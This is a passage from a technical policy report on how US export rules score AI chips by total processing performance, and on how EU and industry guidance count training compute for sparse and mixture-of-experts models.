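| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| Anything lower | | Not controlled by these lines |

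A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 on a 500 mm² die has a performance density of 6, which puts it in 3A090.a. On an 800 mm² die, the same TPP gives a density of 3.75, which moves the chip to 3A090.b. To fall outside both classes, the chip would need more than 1,875 mm² of logic, over twice the area of the H100's 814 mm² die. The extra silicon makes each unit of computing power more expensive. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 falls outside both classes at any density.

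NVIDIA's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, is just below these thresholds. It performs 148 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold. Its density on the same 814 mm² die is 2.9, below the 3.2 that would put it in 3A090.b. If its sparse figure were used instead, its TPP would be 4,736 and its density 5.8, which would put it in 3A090.b. Although the H20 is below the thresholds, the US government told NVIDIA directly in April 2025 that exporting it to China would require a licence.

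Chips in 3A090.b that are designed or marketed for data centres can go to China under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter notifies BIS, which then has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. The exception doesn't cover data-centre chips in 3A090.a, even those included only because of their performance density. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) objected that there was no logical reason to exclude a chip scoring below 4,800, since BIS doesn't control chips with such scores at all if they aren't meant for data centres. But BIS was concerned about combining chips, and operators combine them by the thousand in data centres. That is a reason to treat data-centre chips differently, although it doesn't explain why the density threshold is exactly 5.92.

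### Scores with and without sparsity

The next table gives the TPP of several data-centre chips at the precision that produces the highest value. The last column shows what their TPP would be if exporters used the sparse figure.

| Chip | Dense rate (trillions per second) × bits | TPP | Score from the sparse figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 4,736 |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 9,984 |
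| H100 and H200 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 31,664 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 × 16 | 20,918 | 41,837 |
| B200, as fitted in the GB200 | 10,000 × 4 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra, as fitted in the GB300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Rubin | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 200,000 |

The dense rule does not change which chips in this table are over the 4,800 line. The A100 and everything above it are over the line on either count, and the H20 is under it on both. But sparse figures would give the B200 and Blackwell Ultra the same score, hiding Blackwell Ultra's faster dense arithmetic.

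### Gaming cards just under 4,800

The dense rule determines the outcome for two graphics cards that NVIDIA made for China, both reduced versions of cards that score above 4,800.

The RTX 4090's dense 8-bit rate is half of its advertised 1,321 AI TOPS, which gives a TPP of 5,284. For the RTX 4090 D, NVIDIA reduced the number of general-purpose cores from 16,384 to 14,592 and cut the matrix units proportionally. The advertised rate fell to 1,177 AI TOPS, which gives a dense rate of 588.5 TOPS and a TPP of 4,708.

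The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704, based on NVIDIA's rating for 4-bit operations. The RTX 5090 D has the same number of general-purpose cores but a lower AI rating of 2,375 TOPS. Its dense rate is half that, or 1,187.5 TOPS, and multiplying by the bit length of 4 gives a TPP of 4,750, about 1% below the 4,800 threshold.

| Card | Advertised AI TOPS | Dense rate × bits | TPP | Score from the sparse figure |
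|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 660.5 × 8 | 5,284 | 10,568 |
| RTX 4090 D | 1,177 | 588.5 × 8 | 4,708 | 9,416 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 1,676 × 4 | 6,704 | 13,408 |
| RTX 5090 D | 2,375 | 1,187.5 × 4 | 4,750 | 9,500 |

If exporters had to use the advertised figures, both D cards would score almost twice the threshold.

Despite their low TPP, these cards would fall under 3A090.a if NVIDIA sold them for data centres, because of their performance densities. The 4090 D has a die of about 609 mm² and a performance density of 7.7, and the 5090 D has a die of about 750 mm² and a performance density of 6.3. Both cards are exempt under Note 2 to the entry, which excludes chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres.

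The ordinary RTX 4090 and 5090 could in principle go to China under the NAC exception, which is open to non-data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more. A card that scores just below 4,800 avoids the procedure, which suits large individual orders better than shop sales. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirmed that the exporter has to submit the card's TPP, its performance density and a datasheet or other evidence of how it is marketed. Each notification can name only one end user, and a distributor can't be a party to it. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips sold to the general public, but the February 2025 text doesn't include such an exemption.

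The RTX 5090 D also exposes a gap in step 5, because Technical Note 2 doesn't define a processing unit. The card's TPP of 4,750 counts only the matrix units, but its general-purpose cores can also perform multiply-accumulates, at about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Counting them as a separate processing unit would add about 3,350, for a total of roughly 8,100. NVIDIA evidently doesn't add the two, since doing so would put the card well over the threshold it seems designed to stay under.

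### The rules in force in December 2026

The published rules are stricter than the ones BIS enforces. Entry 3A090 still includes the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips, introduced in January 2025. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule and would replace it, but had issued no replacement by June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The 2023 controls therefore still matter, and they cover China, other countries under a US arms embargo and a further group from which chips might be diverted. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also needs a licence, as reported in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

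The AI Diffusion Rule also limited total TPP across chips. It capped many countries at 790 million TPP each and let exporters send up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one buyer without a licence. BIS seems to have based these limits on the H100's dense score, since 26.9 million TPP is almost exactly 1,700 H100s and 790 million is about 50,000. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the smaller limit was already out of date because the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled in two years. At Rubin's score, that limit is only 192 chips. The association also warned that chips could count against several countries' caps as they moved between factories, and gave an example in which 0.9 million TPP was counted as 2.7 million.

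In January 2026, BIS relaxed its licensing policy for exports of some chips to China and Macau. These exports still need a licence, but BIS now considers applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the policy applies to exports from the United States and excludes restricted users and uses.

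This policy defines TPP by reference to Technical Note 2, so it keeps the dense rule. If sparse operations counted, neither chip would qualify, because the H200 would score 31,664 and the MI325X about 41,800, both well above the ceiling. Even on the dense count, the MI325X qualifies only narrowly. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts its score at 20,800 by rounding its speed down to 1,300 teraflops. The more exact figure of 1,307.4 gives 20,918, which is 0.4% below the ceiling.

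The November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The dense rule should apply here too, because TPP is already a defined score. BIS's instructions for licence applications, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, treat the aggregate as the sum of each chip's TPP and refer applicants to the Technical Notes to 3A090.

For Rubin, the difference could determine whether a data centre crosses the threshold. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has an aggregate TPP of 72 × 140,000 = 10,080,000, so a data centre could provide a whole rack to Chinese companies and stay below the 12,000,000 threshold. If exporters used the 50-petaflop figure, the same rack would count as 14,400,000 and exceed it. If they halved the 50 petaflops, they would calculate that 120 GPUs fit within the limit, when the correct number is 85.

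Congress has also considered bills that would write TPP thresholds into statute. Such a law would keep the dense rule if it defined TPP by reference to Technical Note 2, because that would include point 3. If it copied only the formula and the instruction to use the manufacturer's highest claim, exporters would again be unsure whether the H100 scores 15,832 or 31,664.

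## Classifying chips built to skip zeros

A GPU using the 2:4 pattern has one sparse peak, because the pattern fixes how many multiplications the GPU skips. Some manufacturers design the whole chip around skipping zeros and advertise speeds of 8, 10 or 32 times the dense rate. An exporter who uses the wrong figure for one of these chips makes a much larger error than with a GPU.

### Why there is no single sparse peak

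Many of these chips detect zeros while they run. As Gong, Ji and colleagues explain in *SAVE*, a small circuit checks both inputs before a multiplication, and if either is zero, the processor can skip it. But processors usually multiply many pairs at once, so skipping one pair saves no time unless a non-zero pair takes its place. Their design fills the empty places with pairs from other instructions.

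If a share z of the multiplications involve a zero and the chip can skip them all in no time, it finishes 1/(1 − z) times as fast. That is 8 times as fast when z is 87.5% and 100 times when z is 99%. The speedup has no upper limit, so a manufacturer has to assume a value for z before it can advertise a sparse rate. The dense peak needs no such assumption, because it depends only on the number of multipliers and the clock speed.

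Real speedups are smaller than the formula suggests. ReLU, a common step that turns negative numbers into zero, outputs zeros 40–90% of the time, which by the formula would allow chips to run 1.7 to 10 times as fast. In simulations of image-recognition and translation networks, Gong and colleagues' design ran models 1.37 to 1.68 times as fast.

### Cerebras's wafer-scale engine

The American company Cerebras makes each processor from almost a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into separate chips. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 small cores. Cerebras cores start work when data reach them, and they compute only on non-zero data, according to *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models on the Cerebras Wafer Scale Engine* (2024).

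Cerebras (2024) announced the WSE-3 with "125 petaflops of peak AI performance", which is a sparse figure. Xie, Nanos and Kan's *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (2026) gives the sparsity factor as eight, which makes the dense rate 15.6 petaflops at 16 bits. XPU.pub's *Cerebras WSE-3 Targets the Biggest AI Models with Twice WSE-2's FP16 Performance* (2024) gives the factor as ten, which would make the dense rate 12.5 petaflops.

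The hardware supports the factor of eight. Each WSE-3 core can perform eight 16-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, and each of these counts as two operations. At the previous model's speed of 1.1 billion cycles per second, the chip's 900,000 cores would reach 900,000 × 8 × 2 × 1.1 billion operations per second, or 15.8 petaflops. The older WSE-2 has 850,000 cores that do half as much per cycle, which gives 7.5 petaflops. That matches the rate in Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* and is a tenth of the advertised 75 petaflops. Because Cerebras changed the factor from ten to eight between generations, its sparse figure rose by two thirds while the dense rate doubled.

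The WSE-3 is straightforward to classify under the US wording. It is one integrated circuit with digital processing units, and it multiplies both sparse and dense matrices, so its TPP is calculated from the dense rate, giving 15,625 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 250,000. The sparse rate would give 2,000,000, and both figures are far above the 4,800 threshold. The WSE-3's predecessor has a TPP of 120,000, and Cerebras obtained a US licence to sell systems containing that chip in the United Arab Emirates, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*.

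The choice between the dense and sparse figures matters more when chips' scores are added together. Using the dense figure, a data centre could provide 48 of these wafers to Chinese companies without exceeding the 12,000,000 aggregate limit, but only six if exporters used the sparse figure. The choice would also matter if Cerebras cut the wafer into its 84 identical dies. Under the dense figure, each die would score about 2,976, have a performance density of 5.4 and fall in the less strict class, 3A090.b. The sparse figure would raise its score to about 23,800 and put it in 3A090.a.

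Exporters can't rely on marketing material for the dense rate. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Cerebras has not disclosed a dense equivalent for the 125 petaflops. The company's product page for a faster version, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, lists 250 petaflops per wafer without calling the figure sparse. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* identifies it as sparse in a footnote to the specifications, as does ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026). The faster chip's TPP is 500,000 if the sparse rate is eight times the dense rate, and 400,000 if it is ten times.

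Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras launches 900,000-core 125 PetaFLOPS wafer-scale processor for AI* called the WSE-3 theoretically equivalent to about 62 H100s. The comparison is flawed because the Cerebras figure assumes an eightfold speedup from sparsity, while the NVIDIA figure assumes a twofold one. On dense rates, the WSE-3 is equivalent to about 16 H100s.

Independent measurements confirm that the chip benefits from zeros, but they don't test the factor of eight. *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (Shah, Di and Becchi, 2026) describes programs that send the wafer only the non-zero values of a matrix, each with its position. With 90% zeros, the wafer multiplied a sparse matrix by a dense one up to 100 times as fast as a conventional processor. Above 99%, where the formula predicts the largest gains, the advantage shrank and sometimes disappeared, because moving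 data to and from the wafer took too long relative to the little computation that remained.

### Moffett AI's accelerators

Moffett AI, a Shenzhen start-up, sells cards for running trained models. Its Antoum chip can skip up to 31 of every 32 multiplications. *Moffett Antoum* (Xiao, 2023), the company's Hot Chips presentation, describes a fixed pattern of zeros that developers create in advance by pruning. The chip therefore doesn't search for zeros as Cerebras's chips do. Software divides the parameters into banks of 16, 32 or 64 and keeps the same number in each bank. At the maximum setting, a bank of 64 keeps two values. The method resembles 2:4 sparsity with a much higher, adjustable share of zeros, so the chip has a predictable peak at each setting.

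Xiao gives the chip's dense rate as 29.5 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The layout confirms this rate. The chip has 18,432 multipliers (4 subsystems × 8 clusters × 72 processing elements × 8 multipliers), each performing two operations per cycle at 800 million cycles per second.

The chip also handles dense matrices, so the dense rule applies. Its matrix units have a TPP of 236 at 8 bits and about the same at 16. A separate vector processor adds 3.7 teraflops at 16 bits, which Moffett includes in its 16-bit rating of 18.4 teraflops for a single-chip card. The US formula also requires adding the units together, which gives a TPP of 294.

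Moffett's largest card, the S30, has three of these chips and a dense rating of 88.5 TOPS. According to TechInsights' *Moffett Chip Targets AI Sparsity*, the company rates the card at 2.8 petaops (2,800 TOPS), 32 times the dense rate. TechInsights calls this a "common marketing trick".

Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, show that some of the gain is real. Companies in MLPerf's closed division run the same model so that their hardware can be compared. HPCwire's *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference* (2022) explains that sparsity can make the comparison unfair because it usually involves changing the model. Moffett therefore had to enter the open division, according to ServeTheHome's *Moffett Antoum AI Inference Accelerator at Hot Chips 2023* (2023).

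There, the S30 processed 96,597 images per second with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. An unpruned ResNet-50 needs about 8.2 billion operations per image, so the card's dense-equivalent rate was about 790 trillion operations per second. This rate is nine times the card's dense rating, though well below 32 times, and it exceeds the A100's dense 8-bit peak of 624 trillion, even though the card's three chips have a combined score of only 883.

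### Intel's Loihi 2

Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic research chip, meaning its design borrows from the brain. It divides a network into artificial neurons that send messages to one another. When a neuron sends no message, the chip performs no multiplications for it. Intel measures the chip's work in synaptic operations. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026) equates one synaptic operation with one multiply-accumulate, so each synaptic operation counts as two operations under the US formula.

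Intel (2024) gave two speeds for Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. The first is 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second, which The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) describes as synaptic operations. Doubling this gives 0.76 quadrillion operations per second. The second is 20 quadrillion operations per second, 26 times the doubled figure.

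A footnote in Intel's announcement explains the difference. Intel reached the higher figure, 20 petaops, on a test network with 90% of its connections removed and only 10% of its neurons active at a time. That figure is a dense-equivalent rate that counts the multiplications the chips skipped. If the two kinds of zero are independent, the chips executed about 1% of the multiplications, or about 0.2 petaops.

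The US list of covered chips includes neural processors, and *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes the Hala Point system as fully digital. Loihi 2 can also process dense matrices. In one test by Timcheck and colleagues, every neuron sends a message through a matrix with no zeros. The dense rate is about 0.66 trillion operations per second per chip.

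The bit length is less certain because Loihi 2 stores parameters in at most 8 bits, but its messages can have up to 32, and the US formula uses the larger input. The TPP is 5 at 8 bits and 21 at 32 bits. Even the 20-petaops claim would give a TPP of only 139 per chip at 8 bits, so Loihi 2 is not near a threshold under any reading.

The speed of a chip built to skip zeros depends on where the zeros are in a sparse network. In Timcheck and colleagues' model, the busiest core or communication link sets the time for each step. Measurements in *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (2025) are consistent with this model. Running time rose in proportion to the synaptic operations on the busiest core, above a minimum that sparsity didn't reduce. If the software stores a matrix in dense form, the chip skips the multiplications by zero but still spends time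 reading the zeros from memory.

| Chip | Dense rate (trillions per second) × bits | TPP | Score from the advertised sparse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-2 | 7,500 × 16 | 120,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 15,625 × 16 | 250,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Moffett Antoum | 18.4 × 16 | 294 | 7,552 |
| Intel Loihi 2 | 0.66 × 8 to 32 | 5 to 21 | 139 (at 8 bits) |

### Scores that are too high or too low

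Antoum is the only chip in the table whose position above or below the 4,800 line depends on which figure is used. Multiplying its 8-bit rate by 32 gives a score of 7,552, about one and a half times the A100's 4,992. On an ordinary dense model, however, the A100's peak is 21 times as high as Antoum's, so a regulator who accepted the sparse rate would control Antoum as if it were much faster than it is on such models.

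The dense score can understate the performance of a chip built to skip zeros. A data-centre chip that performed 180 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits would have a TPP of 1,440, below all the thresholds. If it gained as much from sparsity as Moffett's card did on ResNet-50, it would run a suitably pruned model at the equivalent of 1,620 trillion dense operations per second. That is more than four fifths of the H100's dense 8-bit peak, although the H100's TPP is 11 times as high.

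Underestimating such a chip is a danger only if buyers have useful models with that many zeros. Results for ResNet-50, a small image-recognition network, don't carry over to language models. Xiao also reports response times for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, with 31 of every 32 parameters removed, but gives no accuracy figures. In Qin's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, removing half the parameters ruined the results until the model went through long retraining, which is a reason to doubt that a language model pruned as heavily as BLOOM was would still work well.

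### Chips that handle only sparse matrices

The dense rule in Technical Note 2 covers chips that process "both sparse and dense matrices", as all three manufacturers' chips do. A chip that accepted only sparse matrices would fall outside the rule's wording, and its score would depend on the general instructions to use the theoretical peak and the manufacturer's highest claim.

A chip that accepts only matrices with at most eight non-zero values in every 64 might execute 100 trillion operations per second at 8 bits but be advertised at 800 trillion. Counting executed operations gives a TPP of 800, which is below all the thresholds, while the advertised rate gives 6,400, which is above the 4,800 threshold.

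The argument for 6,400 is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited the dense rule to chips that handle both dense and sparse computation. BIS would not have needed that condition if skipped operations never counted for any chip. Where the dense rule does not apply, the instruction to assume the manufacturer's highest claim applies in full. A practical argument for this reading is that every user of a sparse-only chip runs sparse models and so benefits from the skipping.

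As with GPUs, the definition of MacTOPS favours counting only executed operations, which gives 800. Under Technical Note 2, twice the MacTOPS only "may correspond" to the advertised figure, so a datasheet can use another convention. For a chip that finds zeros as it runs, counting skipped operations would also leave the theoretical peak undefined, because the rate keeps rising with the share of zeros. Counting only executed operations is the better reading, but an exporter relying on it would take a risk that a licence application avoids.

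The gap may apply to very few chips. Software can split a dense block of 64 values into eight sparse blocks, run them one after another and add up the results. The example chip would then process dense matrices at an eighth of its advertised speed, or 100 trillion operations per second. If BIS accepted this as processing dense matrices, the dense rule would apply and the score would again be 800. Technical Note 2 doesn't specify whether the hardware has to support dense matrices directly.

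An exporter can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which would be the most direct way to resolve the question for a particular chip. A test on a matrix without zeros, or a result from MLPerf's closed division, could supply some of the evidence by showing whether the chip can process dense matrices and how fast. But a benchmark can't determine a chip's TPP, because the formula uses the theoretical rate. BIS could resolve the question for all chips by defining TPP as the peak rate of executed multiply-accumulates.

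For some chips made under contract, this question doesn't arise. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's February 2025 text, a company headquartered in China can't qualify as an authorised designer and vouch for its chip's score. The factory can still rely on the transistor count if it packages the chip outside China and the other restricted destinations. Antoum should fall well below the limit of 30 billion transistors. To reach it, the 340 mm² chip would need 88 million transistors per square millimetre, far more than its 12-nanometre process can fit.

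### How much this matters now

No developer is known to have trained a frontier model with unstructured sparsity. According to All About Industries' *WSE-3 AI giant chip with 4 trillion transistors*, Cerebras promoted the WSE-3's sparsity hardware as a way to train models up to eight times as fast. But the open Cerebras-GPT models, which the company trained on its own machines in 2023, were dense.

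Cerebras now sells its hardware mainly for running models. In its prospectus, Cerebras (2026) attributes the growth in demand to fast responses, and OpenAI has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of its systems. OpenAI uses them to run GPT-5.6 Sol about 14 times as fast as usual, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Xie and colleagues attribute this kind of speed to memory on the wafer, which delivers data thousands of times as fast as the memory attached to a GPU. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so neither the dense nor the sparse score reflects the speed these customers are paying for.

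The models themselves limit the use of sparsity. ReLU produced many zeros in older networks without pruning, but newer language models tend to use smoother functions such as GELU and Swish. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, these shrink small values without making them exactly zero, so a chip built to skip zeros has fewer to skip. Developers can still prune parameters, at the risk of losing accuracy. The survey calls sparsity's potential "largely untapped", partly because the gains are hard to predict and companies have put accuracy ahead of computing costs.

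Software and data movement are further obstacles. Cerebras's interface for PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming library, supports sparsity but stores the whole matrix along with a map of its zeros, so sparsity doesn't let a larger matrix fit on the wafer. Shah and colleagues had to program in the company's low-level language. The WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes of memory, compared with 288 for a Blackwell Ultra GPU, and Xie and colleagues consider the connection between wafers its weakest part.

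Independent researchers have had little data for checking performance. *DABench-LLM* (2026), a benchmark of Cerebras and similar hardware, tested the older WSE-2 system because too little chip-level information about its successor was public. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) estimates the speed of sparse language models on Loihi 2 by multiplying a measured dense rate by factors for skipped messages and skipped arithmetic.

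Sparse models could become more common if developers designed them for particular chips. Cerebras's prospectus mentions an agreement with OpenAI to design future models and hardware together, though it doesn't mention sparsity as a goal. A model trained from the start with zeros that the hardware can skip would avoid the problem of pruning a finished one. A chip's dense score would be a poor guide to how fast the chip runs such a model.

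## What training-compute rules say about skipped operations

US chip rules rate a chip that can process both sparse and dense matrices by its dense score. Training-compute rules have no equivalent provision, so developers have to infer from general wording whether idle experts and skipped zeros belong in the total. The answer can depend on a single word, such as "used" or "performed".

### The AI Act's definition

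The 10^25 threshold in Article 51(2) applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", as Erben and colleagues quote it. Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Neither article mentions sparsity, experts or active parameters.

The word "used" favours counting only executed operations, because a developer doesn't use a calculation that the hardware never carries out. This reading excludes idle experts and skipped zeros from the total. A multiplication by zero that an ordinary chip carries out still counts, because it is a mathematical operation. However, this reading relies heavily on one everyday word, and a court might look at the purpose of the threshold instead.

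Article 3(67) counts assignments, which store values, as operations. Read literally, it gives at least three operations for each multiply-accumulate: the multiplication, the addition and the storing of the result. The Commission's formula counts two. The definition also covers only floating-point numbers, so a developer who did part of the training in whole-number arithmetic could argue that this part doesn't count.

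Crossing the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider can contest the classification, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer who stays under the threshold by not counting skipped operations may therefore still face the same obligations.

### What the Commission tells developers to count

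The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines go into more detail. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it can amend or withdraw them as technology changes.

The annex on training compute uses a different definition for each EU threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data that isn't public. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Developers can leave out compute for model evaluations, failed experiments and training a larger model whose knowledge they transfer to a smaller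 one.

The annex has no rule for mixture-of-experts models, but its general method can be applied to them. Developers multiply the number of training passes by the "total number of operations performed in a full pass". A full pass means running data forward through the model and then sending correction signals back through it. The hardware performs no operations in either direction for an expert that is idle for a given token, and that expert contributes nothing to the parameter updates the token produces. Both EU definitions therefore suggest counting by active parameters.

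The Commission's shortcut formula estimates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. It applies only to "some dense large language models". The annex doesn't define "dense", but in this context it means that every token uses every parameter. The Commission gives no version of the formula for other models, and it doesn't describe any of its eight worked examples as a mixture-of-experts model.

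The annex defines "large" as having well over one twelfth as many parameters as there are tokens in the model's input, which excludes almost no models. For an input of 120,000 tokens, one twelfth is 10,000, and the smallest model in the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters. The 2020 paper that the Commission cites for the formula applies the test to a model's width (the length of the vectors it processes) instead, which does exclude some models.

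The EU's instructions for calculating training compute refer to operations performed. Two other passages could be read as support for counting total parameters. The Commission explains that training compute is useful because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure, and Recital 98 of the AI Act refers to models with at least a billion parameters without distinguishing active parameters from idle ones. But these passages explain why the EU uses a compute threshold, not how to calculate the total. A developer also cannot choose the higher count just to be cautious, because the annex calls for an estimate that is accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement.

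Skipped zeros are harder to count because the number of operations performed depends on the chip. Suppose a training run takes 1.6 × 10^25 operations on ordinary chips, and half of those operations are multiplications by zero. On chips that skip every zero, the same run takes 0.8 × 10^25 operations. Both runs produce the same model, but only the run on ordinary chips exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25.

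The annex's treatment of recomputation suggests a way to avoid this result. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The hardware performs these extra operations, but the European Commission lets developers leave them out, so the EU total isn't strictly a count of executed operations. A developer could argue that multiplications by zero should also be left out because they don't improve the model either. The Commission hasn't endorsed this argument, but it presents its exclusions as examples and expects the list to change, so the argument remains open.

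For now, how to count operations on zeros is mostly a theoretical problem. Idle experts matter much more in practice. For example, DeepSeek-V3's training compute exceeds the EU threshold only if idle experts are counted.

Developers who estimate compute from hardware records start from each chip's "peak theoretical performance", but the annex doesn't specify whether this is the dense or the sparse peak. Its worked examples use 300 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 989 trillion for the H100. These are the dense 16-bit rates, with the A100's rounded down, so the Commission evidently meant dense peaks.

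The 30% margin is a percentage of the developer's reported figure. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 operations, the true total can be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the threshold. For a mixture-of-experts model, the choice between active and total parameters is the most important assumption the developer has to document.

### The industry's guidance

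The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that developers count both integer and floating-point operations, with equal weight at every precision. It also recommends leaving out recomputation, because recomputation saves memory without making the model more capable. The Commission's annex likewise excludes recomputation and counts floating-point operations equally at every precision.

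The Frontier Model Forum's brief mentions mixture-of-experts models only once, in allowing developers to ignore minor parts of the calculation, such as a model's gating networks (its routers). All such approximations together must change the total by less than 5%. The Commission's 30% limit covers every source of error, including incomplete records, so the 5% limit is not a stricter version of it. A router is a very small part of a model, but the idle experts can be most of it, and the brief gives no rule for them or for skipped zeros.

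The forum accepts two methods of calculation. One uses a formula based on the model's architecture, and the other multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed. As described, the second method doesn't correct for utilisation, so it doubles the total for a run at 50% utilisation. If the developer also uses the sparse peak from an H100 datasheet, the total is four times too high. The forum treats this method as a rough first check. An overestimate is acceptable for deciding whether a model needs a more careful count, but it would be a poor figure to report to a regulator.

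### The advice to leave out zeros and idle experts

Erben and colleagues built on the forum's guidance and added a rule for sparse models. For a mixture-of-experts model, they recommend counting only the operations that involve active parameters, and for a model with the 2:4 pattern, only those that involve non-zero parameters.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study as advice to the Commission, and its editors state that readers should not take it as the Commission's position. The centre's pool of experts also contributed to the guidelines, and the annex agrees with the study that all precisions count equally. But the annex does not mention sparse models. The Commission may have thought that "operations performed" already covered them, or may have preferred to leave the question open.

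The study's rule and the Commission's general method give the same answer for idle experts but can differ for zeros. When an ordinary chip multiplies by a parameter that is zero, the Commission's method counts the operation because the chip performs it, but the study's rule leaves it out. In the example where half the run's operations are on zeros, the study's rule gives 0.8 × 10^25 on either kind of chip, provided that all the zeros are in the parameters. This independence from hardware is the main advantage of the study's approach.

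The study's rule doesn't cover zeros in the activations, which chips such as NVIDIA's Rubin and Cerebras's can skip. If the parameter is non-zero and the activation is zero, a literal reading would have developers count the multiplication even when the chip skips it. Erben and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since they want developers to count actual operations. Their example of fine-grained sparsity is the older kind, in which developers prune parameters in advance.

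The study is also inconsistent about how to correct an estimate based on hardware records. In the main text, developers use a different peak speed for fine-grained sparsity, while in the annex they adjust utilisation. Either method can work. Suppose an H100 running a 2:4 sparse model completes work equivalent to 800 trillion dense operations per second but executes only 400 trillion. The developer can get 400 trillion by multiplying the dense peak of 989 trillion by about 40%, or the sparse peak of 1,979 trillion by about 20%. Pairing a peak with the wrong utilisation causes errors. The sparse peak at 40% gives about 800 trillion, which includes the skipped operations, and the dense peak at 20% gives only about 200 trillion.

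The study's main text requires no correction to a hardware-based estimate for mixture-of-experts models, because an idle expert takes up no chip time. Under the annex, developers should still adjust utilisation to reflect actual use. This is harmless if it means measuring utilisation from the operations the chips executed. But a developer who already measured it that way and then reduced it for idle experts would undercount.

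The annex to the study also contains a formula that is easy to misread, for models whose developers freeze some parameters during training. Frozen parameters need four operations per token instead of six, so the formula is (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × training tokens. Here "active" has to mean "not frozen", but in the annex's previous sentence it means "used to process a token". A mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion process each token and none are frozen, needs 6 × 10 billion, or 60 billion, operations per token. Someone who enters 10 billion as the active parameters in the formula gets 420 billion, seven times as many.

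Very low precision causes a different problem. In BitNet, an experimental kind of language model, each parameter takes only one bit, so additions can replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the usual six operations per parameter and token to as few as 0.16, a figure they calculate from the energy the operations use. Simply counting operations gives a much smaller reduction, from six to three, even if every multiplication is removed and every addition kept. Weighting operations by energy also conflicts with their advice to count all precisions equally.

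Erben and colleagues disagree with the European Commission about how to count compute for mixture-of-experts models that developers assemble from existing models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 operations each and combines them as the experts of a single model. The Commission tells developers to include the compute behind any existing parameters they build into a model, which gives 9 × 10^25 operations, nine times the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum would also add up all the computation if the developer trained the combined model further. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which leaves the model just below the threshold. They reason that combining models mostly uses existing capabilities and doesn't necessarily create new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, and suggest that regulators reconsider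 it if this happens. A developer in the EU would be unwise to rely on their rule, since the Commission's guidance counts all ten models.

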